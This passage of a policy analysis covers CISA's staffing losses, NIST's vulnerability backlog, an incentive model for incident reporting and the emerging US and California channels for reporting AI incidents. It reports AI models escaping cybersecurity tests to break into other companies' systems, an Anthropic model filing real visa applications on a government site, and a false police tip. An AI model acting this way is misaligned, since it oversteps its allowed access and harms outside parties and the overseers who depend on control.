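This is a sensible way to use a small staff, because an hour with the company that powers a major port may prevent more harm than an hour with a utility chosen at random. But the method relies on past intelligence, and criminals often attack whoever is easiest to break into. A regional water company will probably not be on the list unless it supplies something more important. It can still report an attack, but it is less likely to have met anyone from CISA beforehand.

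CISA published its wider plan on 26 October 2026 in a ten-page strategy called "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail". The strategy largely confirms roles the agency already had, according to *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years* (Starks, 2026). CISA is to start reviewing its core services within 60 days, carry out changes over the following 180 days, and report on progress after a year. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency is planning this work while rebuilding after staff cuts.

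CISA is reviewing its services after losing a third of its staff, whereas an agency would normally do this before deciding which staff it could spare. Several of the strategy's objectives also depend on capacity the administration had reduced or tried to close, such as work with states, industry and foreign partners. Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, called the agency beleaguered and noted its promise to deepen partnerships. The review could still correct some of the damage if it leads CISA to put new recruits where services are thinnest.

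Two weeks later Andersen sent senior leaders a memo asking them to consider the new priorities in every decision, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the guidance also used terms borrowed from military and intelligence planning to tell staff what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. Regular reporting on that ability would give CISA's leaders better information than they gave Congress in January. Outside partners would benefit only if CISA also told them which kinds of help it had stopped providing.

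### The backlog at NIST

A security service can fall behind without a hostile administration, as happened at NIST, which hosts the AI Safety Institute. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts supplement new CVE records with details that companies need, including a severity score and a machine-readable list of the affected products. In February 2024, under President Biden, the analysts suddenly slowed down. NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in the support it received from other agencies.

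By September 2024 more than 18,000 flaws were waiting for analysis, nearly three-quarters of those published since the slowdown began. NIST hired a contractor and hoped to clear the backlog by the end of that month, but failed. By November it had a full team again and had analysed every waiting flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited ones. But submissions rose by 32% during 2024, so its old pace was no longer enough. In April 2025 NIST stopped routine work on most flaws published before 2018.

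In April 2026 NIST went further and began giving priority to flaws listed in CISA's catalogue and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or that is classed as critical. It still lists other flaws but does not routinely analyse them, and it moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". The queue became shorter largely because of these changes.

The decision was defensible, since attackers use only a small share of published flaws. NIST published its criteria, so a company can tell whether to expect an analysis or look elsewhere. But the change makes CISA's catalogue more important. If CISA is slow to notice that attackers are using a flaw in a product outside the other two groups, NIST may not add the details that an automatic scanner needs.

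### How far the evidence goes

The NIST backlog is a reason not to blame every problem at CISA on the cuts, since demand was rising anyway. Companies and researchers published 48,196 CVE records in 2025, about 132 a day, and by September 2026 the rate was almost twice that. Even a fully staffed team that produced as many advisories as before would have covered a smaller share of the flaws.

Higher output figures can also be a poor measure of how much help CISA provided. Companies and agencies exchange technical signs of attacks through an automated system that CISA runs. The number shared rose from about one million in 2023 to more than ten million in 2024, mainly because of one private participant's contributions. Similarly, 30,000 triaged incidents could include many that took an analyst two minutes. Gottumukkala said CISA had supported more than 4,000 victims in 2025, but that support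 could range from sending a link to a guide to sending a team.

The witnesses have interests too. Some former officials lost jobs they valued, Durkovich and Greene sell substitutes for CISA's services, and Democrats gain from criticising the administration. CISA's leaders were defending their own decisions. Garbarino's testimony deserves extra weight because he was criticising the record of his own party's administration, although he also wanted to press the Senate to confirm Sean Plankey. Nobody has published an independent audit of these services since the cuts.

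It is still fairly safe to conclude that CISA kept publishing warnings, issuing orders to federal agencies and running its automated defences, often at higher volumes than in 2024, but became worse at work that depends on particular people. The loss of advisers, Stern's resignation and the accounts of unanswered requests all suggest this decline, and they come from different kinds of sources.

How much harm the cuts caused is unknown. No public evidence shows that a particular attack succeeded because CISA had too few staff, but such evidence would be hard to find, since a victim that CISA failed to warn may not know that a warning was possible. It is also unclear how the agency would cope with several large attacks at once. One person in industry told CyberScoop that CISA was not ready for a conflict in which China used the access its Volt Typhoon hackers had gained to American infrastructure.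 The incidents CISA's teams handled well in the summer of 2025 were a smaller test, and many of the staff on deferred resignation had already stopped work by then.

CISA could settle much of the argument by publishing how long it takes to answer a serious report, how many requests for a response team it refuses, and how many ransomware warnings it has sent since Stern left. It could collect these figures during the service review.

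## Whether reporters can rely on a federal body: the case of AI incidents

A company that finds an intruder in its network, or learns that its own AI model has broken into someone else's, has to decide whether to tell the government before it knows how the government will respond. CISA does not publish how quickly it answers serious reports or how often it refuses to help, so the company has to guess. Guessing is harder for AI incidents, because several federal bodies have asked for reports since 2025 and none has a long record of handling them.

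### The decision to report

A simple inequality captures the decision. A company, researcher or employee gains by reporting if

p × B + S > C + r × L

- p is the chance that the report leads to a useful response, and B is what that response is worth to the reporter.
- S is the value of any legal protection that comes with reporting.
- C is the cost of reporting, mainly staff time and lawyers' fees.
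- r is the chance that someone discloses the report or uses it against the reporter, and L is the resulting loss.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that B is 100, S is 0, C is 20, r is 0.05 and L is 600. The expected loss from disclosure or misuse is then 0.05 × 600 = 30, which brings the total cost of reporting to 50. The reporter breaks even when p is 0.5.

| Situation | p | r | Expected value of a response | Total cost | Net gain |
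|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful response is likely | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| A useful response is doubtful | 0.4 | 0.05 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| A useful response is likely, but so is misuse | 0.8 | 0.10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The service is as good in the last row as in the first, but the reporter thinks the chance of a leak, or of an official using the report against the company, has risen from 5% to 10%. That change alone eliminates the whole gain. Hiring more analysts would do little to reduce that fear.

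Legal protection can make up for a weak service, up to a point. If the value of that protection, S, rose from 0 to 15, the company that expected a useful response only 40% of the time would gain 5 by reporting, rather than lose 10. S falls when the 2015 information-sharing law lapses.

The formula leaves out some important factors. B covers only the reporter's own benefit, but when a water company reports an intruder, much of the benefit goes to other utilities that receive the warning. A company that considers only itself will therefore report less often than would be best for the country. Company lawyers may also give a large, unlikely loss more weight than its probability justifies. But some people report because they think it is right, or because they expect the incident to become public anyway.

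### How silence spreads

The chance of a useful response, p, depends partly on how many others report, since analysts recognise an attack more easily if they have seen it elsewhere. Suppose 100 companies each value a response at 100, but their total costs of reporting range evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the centre's staff contribute 0.4 to p and each report adds 0.005. If 80 companies report, p is 0.8, which is just enough to keep those 80 reporting.

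Now suppose cuts reduce the staff's contribution to 0.2. At first p falls to 0.6, and 20 companies stop reporting. With only 60 reports, p falls to 0.5 and another ten companies stop. The decline continues in smaller steps until 40 companies are reporting and p is 0.4. The cuts alone lowered p by 0.2, and the missing reports lowered it by another 0.2.

The company in the first example, with total costs of 50, would have kept reporting if the cuts had been the only change, but it stops because other companies have stopped.

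Rebuilding can reverse the process, but probably slowly, because companies have to see or hear of good responses before they expect them. Nobody knows how strong the feedback is in practice, but it is probably weak for automated feeds, which companies set up once and leave running, and stronger for reports that someone has to write during a crisis.

### What is known about reporters' trust

Little direct evidence shows whether companies and researchers trust CISA with their reports, and most of it comes from interviews, many of them anonymous. People in industry no longer knew whom to call, and some of the researchers who supplied ransomware tips were reconsidering how they dealt with the agency. These complaints mostly concern p, the chance of a useful response. Those interviewed said much less about CISA leaking reports or using them against anyone.

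AI developers have more reason to fear misuse. Before going public in autumn 2026, Anthropic warned investors that government bodies might target it "disproportionately or selectively" because of its political engagement. Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that this could include investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and action against employees' visas.

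Companies list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors sue. The warning also concerned Anthropic's public positions on AI policy, not its incident reports. Still, the administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, so the company has grounds to assume a higher r than a water utility would.

There is also evidence that developers trust the AI centre, CAISI. In June 2026, the White House gave the NSA a leading role in evaluating the most capable models. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, reports that OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations and wanted CAISI to have a more central role. Developers apparently preferred the small centre they knew to an intelligence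 agency. But their support for having CAISI test models before release doesn't show that they would tell it about an accident.

### What the government promised and what it set up

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave CISA and its parent department, DHS, a central role, at least on paper. DHS was to lead a planned AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center for threat information, and the White House wanted to revise CISA's response playbooks to cover AI.

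As of December 2026, the closest thing to the promised centre was a group that came from a later order and other departments. The White House announced in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would use the group to share information about software flaws that advanced AI systems had found, and to coordinate their responses. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, says one purpose was to avoid duplicating work. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name them.

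Trump's June 2026 order had assigned the Treasury, the Defense Department, the NSA and Cairncross's office to set up this collaboration. CISA had a supporting role. Horizon reported that the Treasury would consult CISA on a clearing house for software flaws, apparently the same project. CISA was also to issue directives on protecting federal systems and help operators obtain AI tools for defence.

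A hospital can learn through the group that an AI system has found a flaw in its patient database software. The group is a less obvious place to report that an AI agent has done something nobody asked for, because there may be no software flaw to fix.

The new arrangements also show how quickly the right contact can change. Horizon noted that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier and that few observers would have predicted its new role, and its guide warned that the arrangements might change again in another six months. Less than four months later, in October, Trump put a new task force in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI.

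Congress may add another reporting channel. A draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee listed a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such a programme could suit military contractors, but a company that sells the same model to the armed forces and to banks might have to report the same failure to two or three offices.

| Federal channel | Who is responsible | What it handles | Status in early December 2026 |
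|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting form | CISA | Cyber incidents | Open; largely voluntary for companies |
| Coordination group | Treasury, Defense Department, NSA and National Cyber Director | Software flaws that AI systems find | Announced in July 2026 |
| Practices for incident response | NIST, NSA and CISA | Advice to AI companies, including to notify the government | Published in October 2026; voluntary |
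| Reporting system for AI developers | Emil Michael, Defense Department | Early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems at developers | In preparation |

None of these channels provides a standing response function for AI incidents. CISA built its watch centre to handle cyberattacks, and the others are for exchanging information, giving advice or receiving notices.

### The test incidents of summer 2026

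That summer's incidents are a practical test of these channels. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised some of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face separately reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that had reached a limited set of internal data and credentials.

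Other developers then disclosed similar cases. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic made public four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. British government testers reported another case that was not among those four. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's case involved three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

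No federal rule on AI incidents told developers whom to notify or in what order. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Those researchers had no designated federal contact for AI incidents either.

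Federal bodies had roles in the part of each incident that looked like an ordinary intrusion. A company whose systems a model had entered could report the intrusion to CISA and ask for help, but CISA could decline. The rule requiring critical infrastructure operators to report was still unfinished. The FBI leads federal investigations of cyber intrusions. CAISI knew the developers and their models, but nobody had given it the job of receiving their incident reports, and it had only an acting head for much of this period.

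The reporting formula also applies differently to these incidents. In an ordinary attack, the victim reports and gets most of the benefit. In the test incidents, the developer knew most about what its model had done, but the company whose systems the model had entered needed the help. B was therefore small for the developer, while L could include lawsuits, a criminal investigation and lost customers. Voluntary reporting is likely to work worst for AI incidents in which the developer's information is most valuable.

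Some developers disclosed incidents anyway. They may have wanted to warn others, or expected the incident to become public. A developer that announces its own incident can also be the first to explain it. But these motives are weaker when an incident is embarrassing and unlikely to become public otherwise.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the October disclosure

After the summer's incidents, Trump and the leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have outside auditors check them and create board committees to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord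 was voluntary, though its text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were also to take part, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

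The force had its first case within a week. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), one of Anthropic's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it submitted applications through the real form on a State Department website. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Police in Philadelphia separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

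The sequence is clearer than for the summer incidents, mainly because of *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May and August | The model submits 20 visa applications, 19 of them in August |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic tells the task force, whose leaders issue a public statement; Anthropic publishes its own report that evening |
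| 15 October | The task force holds its first formal meeting and gives Michael the job of designing a reporting process |
| 16 October | NIST, the NSA and CISA publish voluntary practices for incident response |

Anthropic told the affected department first, then the White House task force and then the public. The task force had existed for five days and had not yet held a formal meeting. The order was sensible, but Anthropic had to choose it without an established procedure. Curi and colleagues do not mention CISA or the AI centre among the bodies Anthropic contacted.

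The task force's leaders said on 9 October that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional", but a week later the advice from NIST, the NSA and CISA was still voluntary. A task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies without a statute or a regulation issued under one. Curi and colleagues pointed out that the leaders had not explained what penalties a company would face for failing to report or who would enforce them.

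The statement may also have discouraged other companies from reporting. Anthropic had voluntarily reported incidents that, as far as is publicly known, the government had not discovered itself. On the same day, the task force accused it of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and demanded help for anyone harmed. Officials had good reason to be annoyed that a model had filed false applications, and they announced no penalty. But lawyers at other companies would notice that a voluntary report had led to a public rebuke within hours.

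At the meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cyber security and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on the control and accountability of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that they did not discuss new laws or rules.

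Michael's system could become the channel that was missing in the summer. It is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting around a model's safeguards). But an incident in January 2027 may still need attention two years later, when a different official or even a different department might be responsible for it. Developers will want to know who will have the reports then.

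### CISA's absence

The day after Trump's announcement, CISA had no visible role in the task force, although the task force was supposed to coordinate with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA still had no visible role four weeks later, when experts warned that the task force could struggle with that coordination without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

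The White House may have had practical reasons to look beyond CISA, which had lost a third of its staff and had no confirmed director to speak for it. A task force that includes the Treasury secretary and the head of the intelligence agencies can also get decisions from the president much faster.

But those officials have no watch centre that companies can call at night and no advisers who know the local water company. If the government wants to warn operators about a dangerous AI agent, it will probably need CISA's contacts. Leaving CISA out also gives operators another reason to wonder whether their usual contact at the agency still matters.

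In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed almost the opposite. It wanted the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and make CISA the lead agency for its cyber security. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, argued that CISA already coordinates across departments and leads work on eight other sectors. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that developers would gain access to federal services, including incident response, often for free.

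With a designated lead, developers would know whom to call. Matt Hayden, a former senior DHS official, agreed that the government would eventually treat the most advanced models as critical infrastructure, but predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead. The designation would not give CISA more analysts, and its existing duties would still fit poorly with incidents that did not involve an attack.

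### The November talks on encouraging reports

The task force discussed reporting again on 12 November, including legal protection for operators of critical services that disclose attacks. Michael also described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cyber security information. EconoTimes reports that one of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response, while the others cover cooperation with infrastructure operators and law enforcement.

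The members had moved from threatening silent companies to considering a larger S in the formula. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an unconfirmed account published by the software company Emergent, went further and said the task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents.

A federal agency's promise of leniency would only partly protect a company that reports an AI incident. The agency cannot stop a victim from suing or bind a state attorney general. Its next leaders could also withdraw the promise and, unless the law prevented it, apply the change to old reports. A company deciding whether to report an incident today has to consider how officials might treat that report several years from now.

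This worry is realistic because a developer that reports to the task force gives information to a group whose leaders include the head of an agency that could investigate it. Ferguson leads the FTC, which can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. In the October statement, AI companies were also told to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

### The June export controls and candour

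The Commerce Department has a similar conflict of roles. It houses the AI centre, which depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, but it also controls exports. On 12 June 2026 the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

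Horizon describes the purpose as restricting foreign access. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from people abroad who might use it against the United States. Claims Journal reported that officials worried hostile users could use powerful AI systems to attack banks, hospitals and energy networks. An AI company often cannot tell where its users are or what citizenship they hold, which may be why the restriction led to a complete withdrawal.

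There is a serious case for such a power. If a new model can find weaknesses in essential services faster than their owners can repair them, officials should be able to act before an attack. An export order also takes effect far sooner than a new law.

But the same power can make developers less frank. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, is separate from NIST, but both belong to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. A developer that tells the AI centre about a serious failure has to consider whether another part of the department will use the information to restrict its model. This possibility can worry the developer's lawyers even if the department has never done so.

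Losing its two best models for almost three weeks could cost a company far more than the centre's advice is worth. In the illustrative example, doubling L from 600 to 1,200 raises the break-even value of p from 0.5 to 0.8. The company would then report only if it was fairly confident of a useful response.

Companies are more likely to be cautious than to lie outright. A company might wait until its investigation is complete, describe an incident narrowly or answer only the exact question a tester asked. Such a report could satisfy a voluntary agreement but be of little use to other developers. The centre would have difficulty noticing this because it usually depends on the developer for the facts.

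The evidence after June does not show that companies stopped disclosing incidents. Anthropic disclosed its four test incidents in the three months after the withdrawal and went to the State Department in October. A government with strong powers can also make hiding incidents riskier, if companies expect it to find what they hide and punish them more severely. But outsiders see only the incidents that companies disclose or researchers find, so this record is of little use in estimating how many reports the June episode prevented.

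### California's reporting duty

Developers already have a legal duty to report some AI incidents to a state government rather than a federal body. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

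The state law answers several questions that the federal government has left open. It names an office to receive reports, sets deadlines and exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Members of the public, including independent researchers, can also use the reporting system. Developers that fail to report face a penalty, which gives them a reason to report even when they see no other benefit in doing so.

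However, the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after a developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

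The summer's test incidents probably met none of these conditions, because nobody reported injuries or damage on that scale and Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. The visa applications probably did not qualify either. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it can miss a capable model trained more efficiently.

California's office is also part of an executive branch, and a later governor could neglect it. But the duty to report is in a statute, which a governor cannot repeal alone. The law also lets the office accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, so Michael's system could eventually spare developers from reporting the same incident twice. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the reports without identifying the companies.

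## Protecting a response function that stays inside the executive branch

A company that no longer trusts a federal body with its reports might prefer to send them to a non-profit, or to a commission that the president cannot direct. Either would lack some of CISA's current powers.

### The case for executive hosting

CISA has two powers that MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, lacks. It can order a civilian department to disconnect a compromised product, and its director can use a subpoena to find the owner of a vulnerable machine.

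Executive agencies also have better access to intelligence. Spies and military hackers sometimes learn of an intrusion before the victim does, and can share that information more easily with cleared officials in another department than with outsiders. Some of CISA's ransomware tips came from intelligence agencies.

A large incident involves several agencies. If the FBI wants to watch an intruder and CISA wants to lock the intruder out, the White House can settle the dispute the same day, because both agencies answer to the president. A body without White House backing can lose its role, as the AI centre did when the White House left it out of classified model testing in June 2026.

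There is also a democratic argument that voters who think an agency has lost its way should be able to elect someone who will change it. The Supreme Court relied on this idea in June 2026 when it held that the president must be able to dismiss executive officials so that they "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026). Trump made a similar case that month in an order on civil servants, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026). According to the order, barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct. Many people who oppose the cuts at CISA would also want a later president to be able to reverse them.

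Insulating an agency from the president has drawbacks. Congress has often designed agencies to limit presidential influence, for example by putting them under boards whose members serve fixed terms. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that insulated agencies tend to outlast others, so presidents may inherit more and more agencies they cannot direct. An insulated response centre could refuse to move staff to a new threat, or continue work that voters had rejected.

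But changing an agency's priorities is different from letting its basic service fail. A president has a good claim to decide whether CISA works on election misinformation. Leaving a water company's report unread is much harder to justify, and no administration has asked for that. Safeguards are easiest to defend if they cover only the core work of taking reports, assessing them, coordinating a response, warning others and keeping records.

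### Research on how long agencies last

Politicians close agencies more often than people commonly think. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that 62% of US agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of the study in Wilson Quarterly, gives the count as 251 of 426, or 59%. Lewis also found that an agency's risk of termination rose when its opponents gained power, and that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure.

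The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science. It belonged to Congress, so no president could direct it, but a new congressional majority cut off its funding in 1995, and it closed.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) questions the belief that an agency becomes steadily safer as it gets older. In its model, politicians close an agency only after learning enough about it to judge it a failure, so the risk does not simply fall with age. The model also predicts fewer closures when deficits are high, if closing an agency costs money. At the start of 2025, CISA was six years old and the AI Safety Institute was 14 months old, and on this theory neither was certain to have passed the dangerous period.

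Later scholars have disputed when an agency can be said to have ended. Libgober (2020) asks whether it has ended if its former staff do the same work in a new legal body. Researchers who say no find much more continuity than those who use a formal definition. For example, someone who goes by names could say that the AI Safety Institute ended in June 2025, while someone who follows its staff and testing work would say it still exists.

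CISA counts as a survivor under either definition, although it lost a third of its staff. Studies of agency termination are therefore a weak guide to a more common danger for reporters, that an agency survives but stops answering them.

### A worked example

Suppose a response function has a 15% chance each year of a break in service, meaning a period when reporters cannot rely on getting an answer. If each year's risk is independent, the chance of five unbroken years is 0.85⁵, or 44%. With a yearly risk of 5%, it is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Over ten years, the chances are 20% and 60%. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

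A break can start with money, staff, mandate, leadership, or outside contracts and laws. If each of these five routes has an independent 3% chance of causing a break in any year, the combined yearly risk is about 14%, and the chance of five years without a break is 47%. Closing one route completely would raise that chance only to 54%. Reducing the yearly risk on all five routes to 1% each would raise it to 78%.

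One administration can cut staff, budget and mission together, as happened to CISA in 2025, so the routes are connected in practice. A safeguard that depends on the administration's support would have been of little use that year.

### A founding statute

CISA lost a third of its staff despite having a founding statute, while the AI Safety Institute, which had none, apparently kept most of its people.

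A statute is still worth having, because it means only Congress can abolish CISA. The commerce secretary could presumably close the AI centre without a vote in Congress.

Congress could strengthen CISA's statute by setting a minimum number of qualified people for each shift, which auditors could check. The minimum would need regular review, because a centre that uses AI to sort reports may need fewer analysts in three years, or analysts with different skills.

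### A named duty with deadlines

Congress could also require CISA to provide specific services by set deadlines, instead of leaving help to its director's discretion. It could require the agency to acknowledge every serious report within four hours, tell whoever filed it within a day whether help is coming, and publish how often it met both deadlines.

Deadlines alone have a poor record, as CISA's overdue rule on mandatory incident reporting shows. If the law instead set a daily duty with published results, neglect would be easier to notice, because each failure would affect an identifiable company. But officials can meet an easy target with an automatic reply, so the law would have to define what counts as an answer.

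Such duties probably face less constitutional risk than limits on dismissing officials. The Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable rules on how agencies carry out their work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

### Multi-year or fee funding

Multi-year funding helped ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, grow while CISA's funding lapsed twice. The core of a response function would need a tiny fraction of what ICE received. Two-year funding, if Congress had passed it in time, could have kept CISA's watch centre fully staffed and its staff paid through both lapses.

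But an administration can spend multi-year money slowly, as the Federal Emergency Management Agency did with its grants in fiscal 2026. Longer funding also gives Congress fewer regular chances to correct an agency that spends badly.

Fees would make a centre less dependent on Congress. A charge for each report would discourage small companies from reporting. A levy on large infrastructure operators and AI developers would avoid that problem, but a centre that depended on payments from a few developers might hesitate to displease them. Membership fees like those at MS-ISAC, the state and local information-sharing centre, could also drive small towns away.

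### A fixed term for the head

Congress could give CISA's director a six-year term, so that the post would not normally become vacant when a new president took office. Until recently, Congress might also have tried to bar the president from dismissing the director without a good reason, but the Supreme Court has now made that much harder.

*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had dismissed. By statute, the president could remove commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use that power. In the Court's view, an agency uses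 executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties.

On the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal, citing the central bank's distinct historical tradition. CISA could hardly claim such a tradition, and its director issues binding orders to agencies and can subpoena companies, so a court would probably strike down a limit on dismissing the director.

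A term without that limit would still be lawful, but weak. The FBI director has a ten-year term, and presidents have dismissed directors before it ended. The term mainly creates an expectation that the director will stay when the presidency changes hands. A term would also not fill an empty post, which has been CISA's main leadership problem since January 2025.

The law is less settled for the head of the AI centre. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect inferior officers, who have limited authority and work under a more senior official. The centre tests models by agreement and cannot compel companies to do anything, which would help the case for protecting its director. The three dissenting justices predicted "chaos" as courts and agencies tried to settle the questions the majority had left open.

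The Congressional Research Service lists other ways for Congress to limit presidential control. One is to put a board in charge and require a quorum for it to act. This would give the Senate more influence, because it could refuse to confirm new members. It would be a poor design for an emergency service, since a few vacancies could stop the service from acting.

The Court also said that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Such an agency could audit CISA or keep copies of its records, but it probably could not give orders to executive departments.

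### Civil service protection

Most permanent career employees have a right to notice before they are dismissed and can appeal. These rights gave CISA limited protection in 2025, because most of the people who left were on probation or had accepted an offer to resign. Some might still have refused the offer if their jobs had been more secure.

The administration has since weakened the protection for some career staff. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published a rule for Schedule Policy/Career, a new category for career jobs that influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that employees in this category lose their usual notice and appeal rights. They also fall outside the law under which an independent office investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. OPM (2026) instead requires agencies to write their own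 policies against such retaliation, so an employee would have to rely for protection on the agency accused of it.

Trump moved the first positions into the new category on 3 June. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 positions with about 8,000 employees, far fewer than the 50,000 the administration had estimated. The Departments of Homeland Security and Commerce were among the five with the most positions on the list.

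The appendix to the White House order lists 52 position descriptions at CISA and four at NIST. Several people can share a description, so these figures are not headcounts. None of the CISA titles mentions incident response, and the four at NIST are all for policy advisers. Analysts who assess reports therefore appear to have kept their protection so far.

Many of the CISA posts are for managers who handle budgets and hiring. Six descriptions cover international affairs, and others include those for a deputy regional director and a branch chief for partnerships. People in these jobs help CISA keep in touch with foreign agencies and private operators.

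By August 2026 the administration had indicated that it was preparing to reclassify more posts, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Undermining independence and eroding transparency* (2026). The group also found 137 federal job advertisements indicating that the new employee would or might be in the category. That status would give a recruit one less reason to choose CISA over a private company.

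Unions and other groups are challenging the change in court. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that the category strips career employees of protections that Congress gave them. Bednar considers the constitutional arguments serious but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to them than lower courts are.

The administration has also dismissed some officials by relying directly on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reported on 4 December that one such case could proceed. This early step does not mean the dismissal was unlawful.

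Even a successful lawsuit may come too late to protect a service. Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit* reports that unions and the government did not reach a settlement in principle over the October 2025 shutdown layoffs until September 2026. An employee who wins a job back after 11 months has probably lost touch with many of the people who used to call.

Congress could define policy-influencing posts more narrowly, or bar agencies from spending money to reclassify certain staff. Exempting the people who receive and assess incident reports would still let the president replace those who set CISA's priorities.

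### Exempting intake staff from furlough

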